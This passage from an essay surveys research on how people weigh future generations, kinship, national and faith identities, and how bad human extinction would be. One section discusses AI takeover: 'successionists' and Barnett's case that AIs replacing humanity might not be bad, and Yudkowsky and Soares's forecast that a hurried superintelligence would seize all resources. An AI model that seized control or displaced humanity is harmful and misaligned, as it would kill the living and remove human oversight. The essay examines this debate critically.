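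*Future altruism* provides better evidence that the preference itself weakens. It reports two experiments in which people chose between hypothetical money for themselves and for someone else. Both payments came immediately, after a short delay or after a long one. Social discounting was weaker when the payments were delayed. If the delay had reduced the value of both payments in the same proportion, people's choices would have stayed the same. But the experiments compared the self with other living people, so they support only the general idea that social distance matters less further in the future.

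People may think of future generations mainly as strangers. Bogard, Jaeger and Syropoulos, in *Social discounting outpredicts temporal discounting*, tested 5,801 undergraduates at 35 universities in 12 countries on their patience about their own rewards and their generosity to socially distant people. Both traits predicted greater concern for future generations, but generosity was the stronger predictor. Although this is a correlation among students, it is evidence against treating neglect of the future as mere impatience. *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* (2021), by the philosopher Harry Lloyd, cites one survey in which people who were more impatient about their own affairs discounted the future less in public policy, and another that found no relation between personal impatience and support for future-oriented policies.

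Because the gap between concern for relatives and concern for strangers narrows over time, appeals to family loyalty in support of long-term policy lose much of their force after a few generations. But people who care about the distant future are unlikely to care only about their own descendants, so a policy that protects everyone's descendants doesn't have to overcome much rivalry between families.

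### Reminding people of their descendants

Telling people about their distant descendants might make those descendants seem less like strangers. Gustav Agneman and three colleagues tried this in a national survey of 1,615 Swedish adults, reported in *Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences*. They asked people how many children they had or planned to have, and told them how many descendants they could expect over the next 250 years. (Someone with two children would have about 2,000 descendants over ten generations if every descendant also had two children.) Participants then divided an imaginary fixed stock of resources among people living today and in the years 2100, 2300 and 2500.

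The present received a disproportionate share, and each later date received less than the one before. The researchers describe the pattern with a quasi-hyperbolic function, which combines a sharp drop after the present with a slower decline later:

U = αc₀ + β Σ cₜ/(1 + γt)

Here c₀ is what the present generation consumes and cₜ is what generation t consumes. α is the weight on the present, β measures the extra reluctance to give anything up now, and γ sets how fast weight declines among later generations. The bracket has to divide cₜ because multiplying by it would give later generations more weight, and participants gave them less.

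As an illustration, if α is 1, β is 0.5, γ is 0.1 and a generation lasts 25 years, the present has a weight of 1, the year 2100 about 0.38, 2300 about 0.24 and 2500 about 0.17. Most of the drop comes before 2100. People who weight generations this way are reluctant to give up resources for their grandchildren's generation, but they distinguish much less between that generation and one living centuries later.

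The function accounted for about 46% of the variation in how people divided the resources. It fitted significantly better than a curve with a constant yearly rate of decline, but Agneman and colleagues call the difference marginal. The sharp drop after the present is clearer than the exact shape of the later decline.

The survey also tested whether the exercise on descendants changed political views. Respondents rated four policies that would reduce emissions by making flights, food, fuel and clothing more expensive. They were told what each policy would cost them, based on their reported spending on those goods. A random half did the exercise before rating the policies, and the other half did it afterwards.

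Average support was about 0.4 points higher on a 10-point scale (15% of a standard deviation) among those who did the exercise first. Support rose whether the personal sacrifice was low, medium or high, though the increase for the aviation policy alone was too small to distinguish from chance. The effect appeared among women and non-binary participants but not clearly among men. The difference between these groups was not statistically reliable, so it is too early to conclude that the exercise doesn't affect men.

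The experiment cannot show that family feeling caused the change. Everyone who learned about their descendants also did the allocation task, and dividing resources with people in 2500 may have been enough to make the future seem more important. The researchers also could not test whether learning about descendants made people more generous to later generations, because the comparison group had already been thinking about climate policy when it divided the resources.

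A later American trial, *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026), isolated the effect of the family tie. It randomly assigned parents of children aged 15 or younger to read a factual climate report, a letter from an unnamed future person, or a letter from their own child. An AI system wrote the letters, using the child's name, age, gender and location for the personal version. Each account described life in 2050 with and without strong climate policies.

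Both kinds of letter increased empathy for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on parents' support for climate policies or on their donations. Compared with the factual report, the child's letter changed support for a package of climate policies by −0.05 points (95% confidence interval −0.25 to 0.14). The share of parents who donated a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity was 4 percentage points higher after the child's letter and 3 points higher after the stranger's, but both differences could be due to chance. The child's letter did no better than the stranger's on either measure.

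The researchers recruited 3,000 parents but analyzed only 1,654, fewer than planned, after excluding those who failed checks or had not read both futures. This left 659 parents in the group that read the report but only 480 in the group that read their child's letter. The researchers had set the exclusion rule in advance, but unequal losses can still make randomly assigned groups differ. At its final size, the trial had roughly a three in four chance of detecting an effect as large as the Swedish one, so it could have missed a small benefit.

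The two results are compatible because the comparison groups differed. The Swedish group rated the policies before any exercise about the future, while the American group had just read a serious account of the same two futures. Thinking about later generations may raise support a little, with no detectable further effect from hearing about them from one's own child. The letters also made parents think the better future was less likely, which could have offset the gain in empathy.

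Earlier studies were more encouraging. Powdthavee and colleagues cite an experiment in which parents invested more in climate action when their own child was watching than when a stranger's child was. In another, parents who wrote a letter to their future child gave more to environmental causes. Writing a letter or facing a real child demands more of a parent than reading text from a machine. These results, like the message tests in which risks to children move people most, concern children whom parents know or can easily imagine, so they are weak evidence about how people feel about the tenth generation.

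### Would special ties justify discounting?

Even if family ties explain some of the decline in concern, they may not justify it. The philosopher Derek Parfit accepted that distance in time roughly correlates with other facts that matter morally, but he thought the correlation too rough to justify discounting the future by a fixed percentage each year. In 1992 he and the economist Tyler Cowen repeated an argument from his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. They allowed that people may care more about their children than about their grandchildren, and more about their grandchildren than about later descendants. But they argued that this extra concern comes on top of what people owe to everyone, so as the tie weakens, a descendant's claim should fall towards a stranger's but no lower.

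One way to write the idea is

w(n) = s + (1 − s)(1/2)^n

where w is the weight of a descendant n generations away, compared with 1 for oneself, and s is the weight of a living stranger. Suppose that s is 1/500. The tenth generation then has a weight of about 1/336, and the twentieth almost exactly 1/500. If weight simply halved each generation, which is a constant rate, the tenth generation would have 1/1,024 and the twentieth less than a millionth.

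In *The only ethical argument for positive δ?* (2022), Andreas Mogensen uses this comparison with strangers to test discount rates. The economist William Nordhaus has used a rate of 1.5% a year for pure time preference in his climate models. At that rate, a person living 500 years from now has 1/1,710 of the weight of someone alive today. To justify this by kinship, people would have to value one relative above 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen considers excessive clan loyalty. He suggests that the weight should never fall below about 1/500. It falls below that limit after about 420 years at a constant rate of 1.5%, and after about 210 years at 3%.

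Such a floor has large consequences if possible future people count at all. If each of Bostrom's 10 million billion future lives had a weight of 1/500, together they would still count as much as 20,000 billion present lives, about 2,500 times the number of people now alive. Avoiding that conclusion requires a different argument, such as the person-affecting view.

Kinship also seems to justify discounting only within a family. A Swede with no relatives in Bangladesh has no family reason to prefer Bangladeshis alive today to those alive in 2200. Mogensen replies that some decisions, including those about climate change and the risks of AI, belong to humanity as a whole. Everyone born later will descend from people alive now, so the living can together have reason to favour the next generation, their children. He compares this to two mothers, strangers to each other, who can together save two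 of three drowning people. Each has a special reason to save only her own child, but together they have most reason to save both children and leave the third person. That reply extends discounting to everyone without removing the floor. Mogensen argues that humanity has no living strangers only by accident, and we could still ask how much less we should care about people discovered on another planet.

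Parfit also held that special ties make no difference when we inflict grave harm. Mogensen finds this hard to believe. Many people who would divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one would think it wrong to do so if that person were their own child. Special ties therefore seem relevant to harm as well as help, and this part of Parfit's case is weaker than the argument about strangers.

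Lloyd goes further and argues that nearness in time itself strengthens some duties, much as friendship does. He imagines someone in a bunker who can stop either a missile that will kill 5,000 people in five days or one that will kill 6,000 in seventy years. Many people he has asked would save the 5,000. Yet he too thinks the weight we give later people must level off above zero.

Lloyd's distinction between how bad a death is and whom we have a stronger duty to save also helps make sense of Frederick's survey. About 64% of respondents thought a death from pollution in 100 years was as bad as one next year. But the median respondent thought a programme would have to save 324 lives a century from now to match one that saved 100 now. These answers conflict only if our duty to save people depends only on how bad their deaths would be. A parent can likewise agree that a stranger's death is as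 bad as their own child's and still save their child.

The public's usual answers about lives a century away also stay within Mogensen's limit. Frederick's median respondent gave such a life about a third of the weight of a present life, and Cropper and colleagues' median respondent gave it one forty-fourth. Respecting the floor also means placing descendants no lower than living strangers, but *Future Generations Hold the Lowest Moral Standing* reports that people rank future generations below marginalised groups alive today, and below animals and plants. Special ties cannot justify that ranking, because they can only add to what a descendant is owed as a stranger. Defending it would take some other reason, such as doubt that future people will exist or that anything done now will help them.

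## Nations, faiths and humanity as objects of concern

Many people also care about the future of groups far larger than a family. A Pole may want there to be Poles in 2300, and a Catholic may want there to be Catholics, whether or not they expect to have descendants then. Such groups are collective identities, meaning that people count them as part of who they are. Kinship weakens over generations, but someone living in 2300 can be as Polish or as Catholic as anyone alive today, so concern based on a collective identity could in principle reach much further than concern based on kinship.

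### A group and its members

Wanting a group's future members to live well is different from wanting the group to continue. Suppose an island nation of 300,000 people has its own language. Over the next century, its young people come to prefer English, marry foreigners and let the old festivals lapse, until no one can read the island's poetry. Nobody forces them to do this, and they are healthy, free and content. An islander today who cares only about how future islanders fare has no reason to regret this, but one who cares about the nation itself has a strong reason, even though no individual is worse off.

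The two concerns can also conflict. A government might save the language by banning foreign books and emigration, but leave the islanders poorer and unhappier.

The example works only if nobody in 2150 misses the language. Real people may be sad that they can't read their grandparents' letters, and anyone who minds their sadness is thinking of the nation's members. It is also unclear who counts as an islander in 2150. The nation has plenty of members if descent is enough, but none if membership requires the language and customs. In the second case, the speakers who might have lived are like Bostrom's possible future people, whom the person-affecting view does not count.

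The test is harder to apply to a faith. Many faiths accept converts, so their future members could be anybody's descendants. Also, a believer who thinks people need the faith to live well will deny that descendants who abandon it could all be living well. For that believer, caring about the members is almost the same as caring about the faith's survival.

### How much people favour their own groups

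Moral universalism means giving strangers nearly the same weight as members of one's own groups. *Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025) measured it among 63,788 people in 60 countries, mostly by telephone, in late 2020 and early 2021. Respondents imagined dividing $1,000, or a comparable sum in local money, between two people with the same standard of living. One was a random stranger from their own country. The other was a relative, a friend, a neighbour, or someone who shared their religion or ethnic background. Each respondent answered two of these five questions, and then divided the money between a compatriot and a stranger from anywhere in the world.

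On average, respondents gave about 63% to the member of their own group. They favoured relatives most, and favoured people who shared only their religion or ethnicity less strongly. Nationality mattered more than one might expect for such an impersonal tie. In the average country, people gave a compatriot 62.5% when the other person was a foreigner.

Cappelen and colleagues also explain how to infer a weight from a split. Suppose that each doubling of a gift benefits the recipient by the same amount. Someone who gives weight α_G to the group member and α_S to the stranger will then give the group member the share

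x = α_G / (α_G + α_S)

A split of 63 to 37 implies that respondents gave a stranger slightly under 60% of the weight they gave a group member. If the benefit of extra money falls faster than this estimate assumes, the same split implies a lower weight, perhaps a third. Both figures are far above the minimum of about 1/500 that Mogensen suggested for distant generations. But the task made it easy to be fair, because the money was imaginary, respondents couldn't keep any of it, and neither recipient was in special need.

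Respondents differed widely. About 26% divided the money equally every time, while 6% always gave everything to their own group. The average share given to the more distant person ranged from about 26% in China, India and Israel to 46% in Ethiopia, but country accounted for only 8.4% of the variation between people. Some of the remaining variation is probably error. About 7% of respondents gave so much to strangers that the researchers concluded the respondents or interviewers had reversed the answers, and switched them back.

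The interviewers asked a random half of the respondents what would be morally right instead of what they would do. This reduced the share for the respondent's own group by only 0.6 percentage points. Most people who favour their own group apparently think that they should, so an advocate cannot assume that they would be more impartial if they lived up to their own principles.

All the recipients in this survey were living people. *Caring for present and future generations alike* (Syropoulos, Law and Young, 2024) provides evidence that universalism extends to the future. It analysed six studies with 4,032 participants, comparing people who strongly endorsed longtermist beliefs, about a quarter of the total, with everyone else. The longtermists showed more moral regard both for future generations and for living people outside their own groups. They also identified more strongly with their community,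 their compatriots and all humans. Their self-reports therefore don't fit the common complaint that longtermists neglect the living. The paper acknowledges, however, that fewer people might have scored highly if the questionnaire had made them trade present welfare for future welfare.

### Identifying with all of humanity

A person can treat humanity as a collective identity. Psychologists measure this by asking, for example, how close someone feels to people in their community, in their country and anywhere in the world. *People Who Identify with All of Humanity Make Less of a Moral Distinction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the answers about people anywhere in the world in four Chinese studies. China is an interesting place to test the idea because its Confucian tradition endorses stronger duties to those who are closer. The sociologist Fei Xiaotong compared Chinese social ties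 to the ripples around a stone thrown into a lake.

Participants placed 18 kinds of people on the moral circle scale, from 0 to 3. The researchers subtracted each participant's average score for people at the fringes, such as foreigners and people with a mental illness, from the score for family and close friends. In the three questionnaire studies, with 301, 303 and 297 participants, those who identified more with humanity tended to have a smaller gap, though the correlations were modest (−0.37, −0.27 and −0.25). In the first study, they also tended to show more concern for people at the fringes, but not less concern for family and friends.

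The other study was an experiment with 151 people. About half saw a picture of the Earth, read a text about the human family, and answered questions about how they would uphold it. The rest saw a blank picture and read about the colour white. The average gap was 1.20 in the first group and 1.58 in the second, a difference of about four fifths of a standard deviation. That is a very large effect for a picture and a short text, and as with the exercise about broken glass, some participants may have given the answers they thought were wanted. Zhao and colleagues note that Western studies have usually found weaker effects, often when participants had to say whether they would give money or make some other sacrifice. Their samples were also young, with average ages of 23 to 25.

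In the last study, the link between identifying with humanity and a smaller gap disappeared among participants who said they often took other people's perspectives, and among those who said they became very upset by others' distress. The researchers explain the two results separately, suggesting, for example, that people who readily see others' viewpoints come to accept the traditional ranking. But scores on the two traits correlated at 0.75, so the two results may be a single finding, and it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

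Studying people who have acted on broad concern is another way to find out whether it reduces concern for family. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism*, compared 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger with 119 effective altruists (who try to do the most good they can with their time and money) and 176 similar members of the public. Both altruistic groups expressed more concern than the public for strangers, stigmatised people and villains. The organ donors expressed as much concern for friends and family as the public did, but the effective altruists expressed less than either group.

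Broad concern doesn't require weaker family ties, though the two sometimes go together. Many advocates of AI safety belong to the effective altruism movement, and they may misjudge the public if they assume it shares their relative detachment from friends and family. The study also found that in all three samples, people who valued loyalty to larger groups more held more impartial attitudes towards helping others, once the researchers had adjusted for other values, including family loyalty. Family loyalty tended to go with less impartial judgements or choices. Appealing to people's patriotism or faith might therefore narrow their concern less than appealing to their love for their children.

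### Groups that last through time

Nations and faiths often have monuments, founding stories and rituals that connect the living with the dead. Sani, Bowe and colleagues (2007), in *Perceived collective continuity*, developed a measure of how strongly people see their group as lasting through time. In studies in two countries, they found that this perception has two parts: believing that the group passes on its norms and traditions, and seeing the events of its history as connected.

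Michael Wohl and Nyla Branscombe have studied collective angst, the fear that a group will not last. French Canadians who felt more of it because they saw English Canada as a threat had a greater desire to strengthen their group, and so did Jewish participants after a reminder of the Holocaust. *One day we might be no more* comes closest to the island example. In three small studies, with 42, 60 and 94 participants, French Canadians who identified strongly with their group became more anxious about its future and more supportive of protecting it when faced with the prospect of losing its distinctiveness. Those who identified weakly did not necessarily react this way. The threat was to the group's distinctiveness, so at least some people care about a culture as well as the welfare of its members.

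This anxiety can make people less generous to outsiders. In three experiments in Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom, Stefaniak and Wohl reminded White participants that their share of the population is shrinking (*In time, we will simply disappear*). Those who believed that one race's gain is another's loss became more anxious about their group's future and less supportive of marginalised groups. Reassurance may have the opposite effect. In an experiment with 250 people, Simić, Sacchi and Perugini (2025) found that expecting the nation to keep its character eased this anxiety and so reduced prejudice against outsiders, but only among people who identified more strongly with the nation (*Our ways will not change*).

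None of this shows that a sense of continuity, or anxiety about losing it, increases concern for the group's future members. The researchers mostly measured willingness to protect the group and attitudes to outsiders. Someone might work hard to keep French alive in Quebec without thinking about whether its speakers in 2150 will be healthy. A strong attachment to an enduring group may even make its members' suffering seem more bearable. The psychologist Dennis Kahn discusses groups that members regard as eternal in *From the Indian Province of Kerala to the Middle East Conflict*, and he has also studied how this outlook relates to enduring the group's suffering.

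Advocates who warn that AI endangers the nation may therefore win over patriots but also make them more hostile to foreigners, whose cooperation a worldwide slowdown would require. Warning of a danger to all humanity avoids this problem, but fewer people may identify with humanity strongly enough to react.

### Why the living may need successors

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what people value now depends on other people living after them. By "afterlife" he means the lives of others after one's own death. He asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but the Earth will be destroyed 30 days after they die. In another case, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, everyone is infertile and humanity will end when the people now alive die.

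Scheffler predicts that in such circumstances people would lose interest in much of what they do. Researchers would find it hard to keep working on a cancer cure that might take 50 years to find. He thinks the loss would spread to scholarship and art, and perhaps even to ordinary pleasures. This is a conjecture about psychology, and no experiment has put anyone in that position. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt replied that many things, such as enjoying music or easing someone's pain, would be as worthwhile as before. The philosopher Susan Wolf thought that people might find meaning in looking after one another.

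Scheffler then attributes the despair to the absence of future people. The infertility case matters here because nobody in it dies early. But it also prevents people who wanted children from having them, and leaves the last generation to grow old with no one younger to produce its food or nurse it. To isolate the effect of having no future people, one would have to imagine that machines do all the work and that everyone alive has already had as many children as they wanted. It is less obvious that people would despair in that case.

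He then points out that people know they and everyone they love will die, and that this doesn't usually stop them from caring about their work. If the end of humanity would stop them, then in this respect the existence of strangers not yet born matters more to them than their own survival. But people have known about their own mortality since childhood, whereas the end of humanity would come as a shock. If everyone had believed until yesterday that they were immortal, they might take the truth about death just as badly.

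Scheffler concludes that people alive today have reasons of their own to want humanity to survive and flourish. Wolf raises the problem of Alvy Singer, the boy in the film *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding. Humanity will eventually die out, but this discourages few adults, so people seem to need humanity to last for a long time but not forever. If so, Scheffler's argument may support concern for the next few centuries, the time today's projects take to produce results, but it can't support concern for the billion years in Bostrom's calculation.

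Even with these limits, the argument is useful because it gives people who care only about the living a reason to fear extinction. How bad people actually think extinction would be is a separate question. People can also need successors without caring how they fare. For example, a composer who writes for posterity needs listeners in 2200 but doesn't need them to be happy.

### What would have to survive

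Scheffler writes about people, but some projects could pass to successors that aren't human. An artificial mind might finish a mathematician's work, but it could hardly take over a campaign against malaria, since it can't catch the disease. Whether a future would satisfy someone's concern depends on what they want to see survive.

| Situation in the year 3000 | Your genes | The human species | Your culture | Your values |
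|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other peoples' descendants live by your ethics, with customs of their own | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Your descendants live in a foreign culture that practises slavery | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Conscious AIs read your country's poetry and treat one another kindly | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AIs pursue goals that no human would recognise | No | No | No | No |

A few people in technology would welcome AIs succeeding humanity in some form. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by reward, has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs killed everyone and humans turned out not to be the final form of intelligent life. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls such people "AI successionists" and describes an invitation-only symposium on how to build a "worthy successor". In *Should The Future Be Human?*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander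 says he would be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were clearly separate individuals. He also considers whether they would be conscious and have art, philosophy and curiosity.

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that the usual case for delaying AI depends on a preference for the human species. He says that case assumes an AI catastrophe would destroy nearly all future value, as a massive asteroid might. But he argues that if AIs replaced humans, they could build a vast civilisation of their own, and an impartial utilitarian, who values wellbeing wherever it occurs, has no reason to prefer a human one. Barnett points out that every generation dies and gives way to another. He agrees that a takeover would be terrible for those it killed, but notes that people alive now also stand to gain from faster medical progress. He compares someone who ranks the survival of the species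 above the interests of actual people to a nationalist who puts the nation above the people living in it.

Some of Barnett's critics reply that AIs may have no experiences at all, in which case their civilisation would contain no wellbeing. Barnett answers that many effective altruists expect advanced AIs to be conscious, and that few have published an argument linking doubts about AI consciousness to the case for delay. Critics also say that children tend to share their parents' values because they share their biology and culture, and that AIs probably won't share human values. Barnett responds that people will train these AIs on human data, and that "human values" is a vague standard when humans disagree so much. One critic also argued that the living have inherited obligations, including a duty not to give away the next generation's influence to machines, but thought such duties were much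 weaker towards very distant generations.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an online supplement, *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they deny that they are favouring their own species. They say they care about minds of every kind and want humanity to build superintelligence one day. But they expect a hurried version to seize all available resources, wipe out any other civilisation it encounters, and leave behind a universe in which nobody feels anything. Someone with no special attachment to humans would oppose that too. This answers Barnett if their forecast is right, but much of the dispute is about whether it is.

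Suppose that a future run by AIs has a fraction v of the value of one run by humans, so that a takeover destroys a share 1 − v of the long-run value. Barnett is right that the usual case often assumes without argument that v is near zero, but the case doesn't need so low a figure. Bostrom values a cut in the risk of one millionth of one percentage point at 100 million lives, and if v is 0.9, that cut is still worth 10 million. The case fails on impartial grounds only if the average value of v is at least 1, or so close to 1 that the remaining benefit no longer outweighs the harm of delay. Barnett says that AI civilisation could turn out far better or far worse than ours and recommends suspending judgement, but that isn't enough to make the average 1. People who want humanity to survive for its own sake have a reason to prevent a takeover even if v is 1 or more, and they should say openly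 that this is their reason.

There is very little evidence about what the public would accept, and the following claims are impressions rather than survey results. Yudkowsky and Soares say that most people don't want a rogue AI to kill them, their families or their friends. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier believes that few people would favour AI over humans, but that these few hold very influential positions.

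Barnett imagines a choice between two futures. In one, everyone lives for another 100 years in a utopia and then dies painlessly, leaving the world to conscious aliens. In the other, everyone lives through two hellish years and dies in pain, and a new set of humans replaces them. He suspects that most people would choose the aliens. They probably would, but that option also gives them 98 more years of life and a gentler death, so the choice suggests only that people wouldn't make an enormous sacrifice for the species. A better survey would keep the lives of everyone alive today the same in every version and vary only who came afterwards: humans with a foreign culture, conscious AIs that had kept the respondents' own culture, or AIs that felt nothing.

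## How bad people think human extinction would be

A person can dread human extinction without caring about future generations, because extinction would also kill everyone alive. At the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit separates those deaths from the loss of future generations by comparing three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone.

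Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Almost anyone would rank them in that order, from best to worst. Parfit asked which step is larger, the one from peace to 99% or the one from 99% to 100%. He expected most people to choose the first, since it involves nearly all the deaths. He thought the second was very much larger, because only the war that kills everyone ends human history. Civilisation is a few thousand years old, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. If all of that possible history took a day, what has happened so far would take a fraction of a second.

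Parfit noted that two different groups would agree with him. Utilitarians such as the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick would regret the loss of the happiness that future people would have had. Others see little value in the sum of happiness, but would regret losing the science, the art and the progress towards a just world that later centuries would have brought. So a person can share Parfit's answer without thinking it good to create more happy people.

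### What the comparison measures

For *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 2,373 people, mostly members of the British and American public, about versions of the comparison. They replaced the wars with unspecified catastrophes and lowered 99% to 80%, so that recovery would seem more plausible.

Let N be the harm of killing everyone now alive, and F the value of the future that extinction would destroy. If humanity recovers fully from losing 80% of its members, that catastrophe does harm of 0.8N, and extinction does harm of N + F. The step from 80% to 100% is then the larger one if

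(N + F) − 0.8N > 0.8N, or F > 0.6N

This answer implies that extinction is more than twice as bad as the smaller catastrophe. Schubert and colleagues say that people who give it find extinction "uniquely bad". For someone who counts only the deaths, extinction is 1.25 times as bad.

A government might be able to lower either the risk of losing 80% of humanity by two percentage points or the risk of extinction by one point, but not both. It should lower the risk of extinction only if extinction would be more than twice as bad as losing 80% of humanity.

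A person doesn't need to be a longtermist to reach that threshold. Anna, who halves the weight of each generation, still gives all later generations together as much weight as the present one, so she would find extinction uniquely bad. The median respondent in the 1990s telephone surveys by Cropper and colleagues probably would not, because their weights for later generations add up to only about a third of the present one's. Someone for whom F is 0.5N cares a good deal about the future but, like someone for whom F is zero, would not find extinction uniquely bad.

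### What people answered

In a preliminary survey of 183 Americans, 78% said that human extinction would be bad. On scales from 1 to 7, respondents felt strongly that it needs to be prevented (6.0 on average) and tended to think that funding prevention is more important than funding areas such as education and health care (5.4). Some of the 22% who did not call extinction bad may have understood the question. *The End of the World*, an Oregon Research Institute proposal for research on public attitudes, raises the possibility that some people are indifferent to extinction or even welcome it.

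Schubert and colleagues then randomly assigned 1,251 Britons and 855 Americans to different versions of Parfit's comparison. Participants first ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Those who ranked the absence of a catastrophe best and the total catastrophe worst then chose which difference was greater, the one between the best and middle outcomes or the one between the middle and worst. The table shows how many of them found extinction uniquely bad.

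| Version | Britons | Americans | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future if humanity survives | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about most people. This suits those who judge AI mainly by what it does for people alive today, as Barnett (2026) does in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*. People devoted to reducing existential risk answered very differently, though only 28 of them answered the plain version. The researchers recruited them through an effective altruism newsletter and related social media groups, where many had probably come across Parfit's example before.

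These percentages leave out everyone who ranked the outcomes in some other order, including 17% of the Britons and 34% of the Oxford students who saw the plain version. If those people count as not finding extinction uniquely bad, the British figures become 19% for the plain version, 39% with the reminder and 67% for the very good future, so the pattern holds. But the students' figure for the plain version falls to 24%, not far above the general public's.

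### Zebras and sterility

Schubert and colleagues suspected that sympathy for the victims draws people's attention to the deaths and away from everything else. In one version, they made the victims zebras to weaken that sympathy. They avoided pigs and dogs because losing those animals would also affect humans. The share who found extinction uniquely bad nearly doubled in both countries.

This fits their explanation, but people also tend to think about wild animals as species rather than as individuals. Conservation campaigns ask the public to save a species, and few people worry about an individual zebra. Respondents may have thought about the question in the same way, in which case their answers reveal little about how they would think about humans if they felt less sympathy for them.

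In the sterility version, 80% or 100% of the world's population becomes unable to have children, but nobody is killed. This harms living people less, so a smaller F should be enough to make the total catastrophe uniquely bad. For example, if becoming sterile is a tenth as bad as being killed, F has to exceed only 0.06N.

By that arithmetic, nearly everyone who gave real weight to the future should have found universal sterility uniquely bad. Fewer than half of the Britons did, and the increase among Americans, from 19% to 29%, was too small to rule out chance. So sympathy for the dying cannot be the main reason people's concern for the future doesn't show in their answers. Some respondents may have considered childlessness a serious harm in itself, or may not have thought ahead to a world without people.

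### Not valued, or not thought of?

Perhaps most people don't value the far future, or perhaps they do but don't think of it unless someone brings it up. If they don't value it, their answers shouldn't change when they are reminded of it or told how good it would be. If they just don't think of it, a reminder should be enough to change most people's answers.

Participants given the reminder were asked to consider the long-term consequences of each outcome. They were told that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and go on to a long future, but would have no future if everyone died. The reminder contained no moral argument, yet it doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. Many people evidently hadn't been thinking about the future, and cared about it once they did. But even with the reminder, half of the Britons and about 60% of the Americans still thought the first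 80% of deaths made a bigger difference than the last 20%. Inattention therefore explains only part of the result without it.

Describing a very good future changed more answers. In this version, survivors eventually live for a very long time in a world without war, crime or depression, where people are much happier than today. If the randomly assigned groups were alike and nobody's answer would have moved the other way, about a quarter of the British public finds extinction uniquely bad without prompting, another quarter does once reminded, another does only if the future would be wonderful, and the last quarter doesn't even then. Among Americans, the corresponding shares are about 19%, 21%, 27% and 33%.

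For many people, the value of the future depends on what it would be like. The 183 Americans in the preliminary survey expected the future to be only slightly better than the present, and the better they expected it to be, the worse they tended to think extinction would be (a correlation of 0.51). Someone who expects the future to be much like the present can reasonably think extinction would be less terrible than Parfit did.

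The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, asked whether describing a utopia to participants was "a bit like leading the witness". The worry is fair, especially since this version also told them that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. It applies less to the reminder, because participants gave the suggested answer only about half the time, and people who merely wanted to please the researchers would have given it more often. The Unjournal also doubts that samples from Prolific represent the British or American public.

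Beliefs about recovery offer another explanation. The plain version didn't say whether humanity would recover from losing 80% of its members. Suppose that a respondent puts the chance of recovery at p. The smaller catastrophe then also carries a risk of losing the future, and extinction is uniquely bad only if

(2p − 1)F > 0.6N

If p is 0.75, F has to exceed 1.2N, twice the original threshold. If p is 0.5 or less, no value of F is large enough. Someone who values the future highly but expects the survivors to die out would therefore give the same answer as someone who doesn't care about it. Both the reminder and the description of a very good future mentioned recovery, so they may have changed what people expected as well as what they thought about. A version that added only a guarantee of recovery would help separate these effects.

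Schubert and colleagues also gave participants a short test of whether they resist answers that are tempting but wrong. Those who scored higher were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, which the researchers take as a hint that careful thought leads towards Parfit's view. But the extinction question required comparing two differences, which is itself tricky, and high scorers may simply have been less likely to misread it.

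Another experiment suggests that people place some value on the far future. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked people to compare a population of 1 million lasting 300,000 years with a population of 1 billion lasting 300 years. People preferred the longer history, even though the total number of people and their happiness were the same in both. Some may have chosen it because they preferred a less crowded planet. But almost all of the longer history lies more than 300 years ahead, and people chose it when the comparison made its length obvious.

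### A priority, but not the highest

People can think extinction would be very bad without wanting its prevention to be society's highest priority. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (2024), by the same four researchers, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, reports five studies of priorities with 2,147 people in the United States and China. Participants wanted society to devote far more resources to preventing extinction. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to be around 30% before prevention became the highest priority.

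People can easily say they want more of something when a survey doesn't ask what they would cut. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a 2018 survey of 395 Americans, also found that people wanted the government to give more priority to preventing extinction. On a scale from 0 to 10, the median respondent rated its current priority at 2.5 and thought it should be 6.2. The priority people wanted seems to depend little on how large they think the danger is, as it was only slightly higher among those who thought extinction more likely, with correlations of less than 0.2.

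In the 2018 survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction within 100 years was also 5%. A fifth of respondents answered zero, and 13% answered 50% or more. In the comments, 49 people volunteered that they rarely or never think about human extinction, which supports the idea that many people neglect the future because it doesn't occur to them.

The 30% threshold is difficult to justify even for someone who cares only about people alive today. With about 8 billion people alive, a 30% chance of extinction amounts to 2.4 billion expected deaths, and a 5% chance to 400 million. Anyone who ranked problems by expected deaths but required a 30% chance before putting extinction first would have to believe that some other problem would cause more than 400 million expected deaths, and perhaps as many as 2.4 billion. One could object that money should go where it achieves most, and that governments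 may be unable to do much about extinction. But most respondents probably didn't calculate expected deaths. They may have chosen 30% because it sounds like a serious chance, in which case it is a poor measure of how much they value the future.

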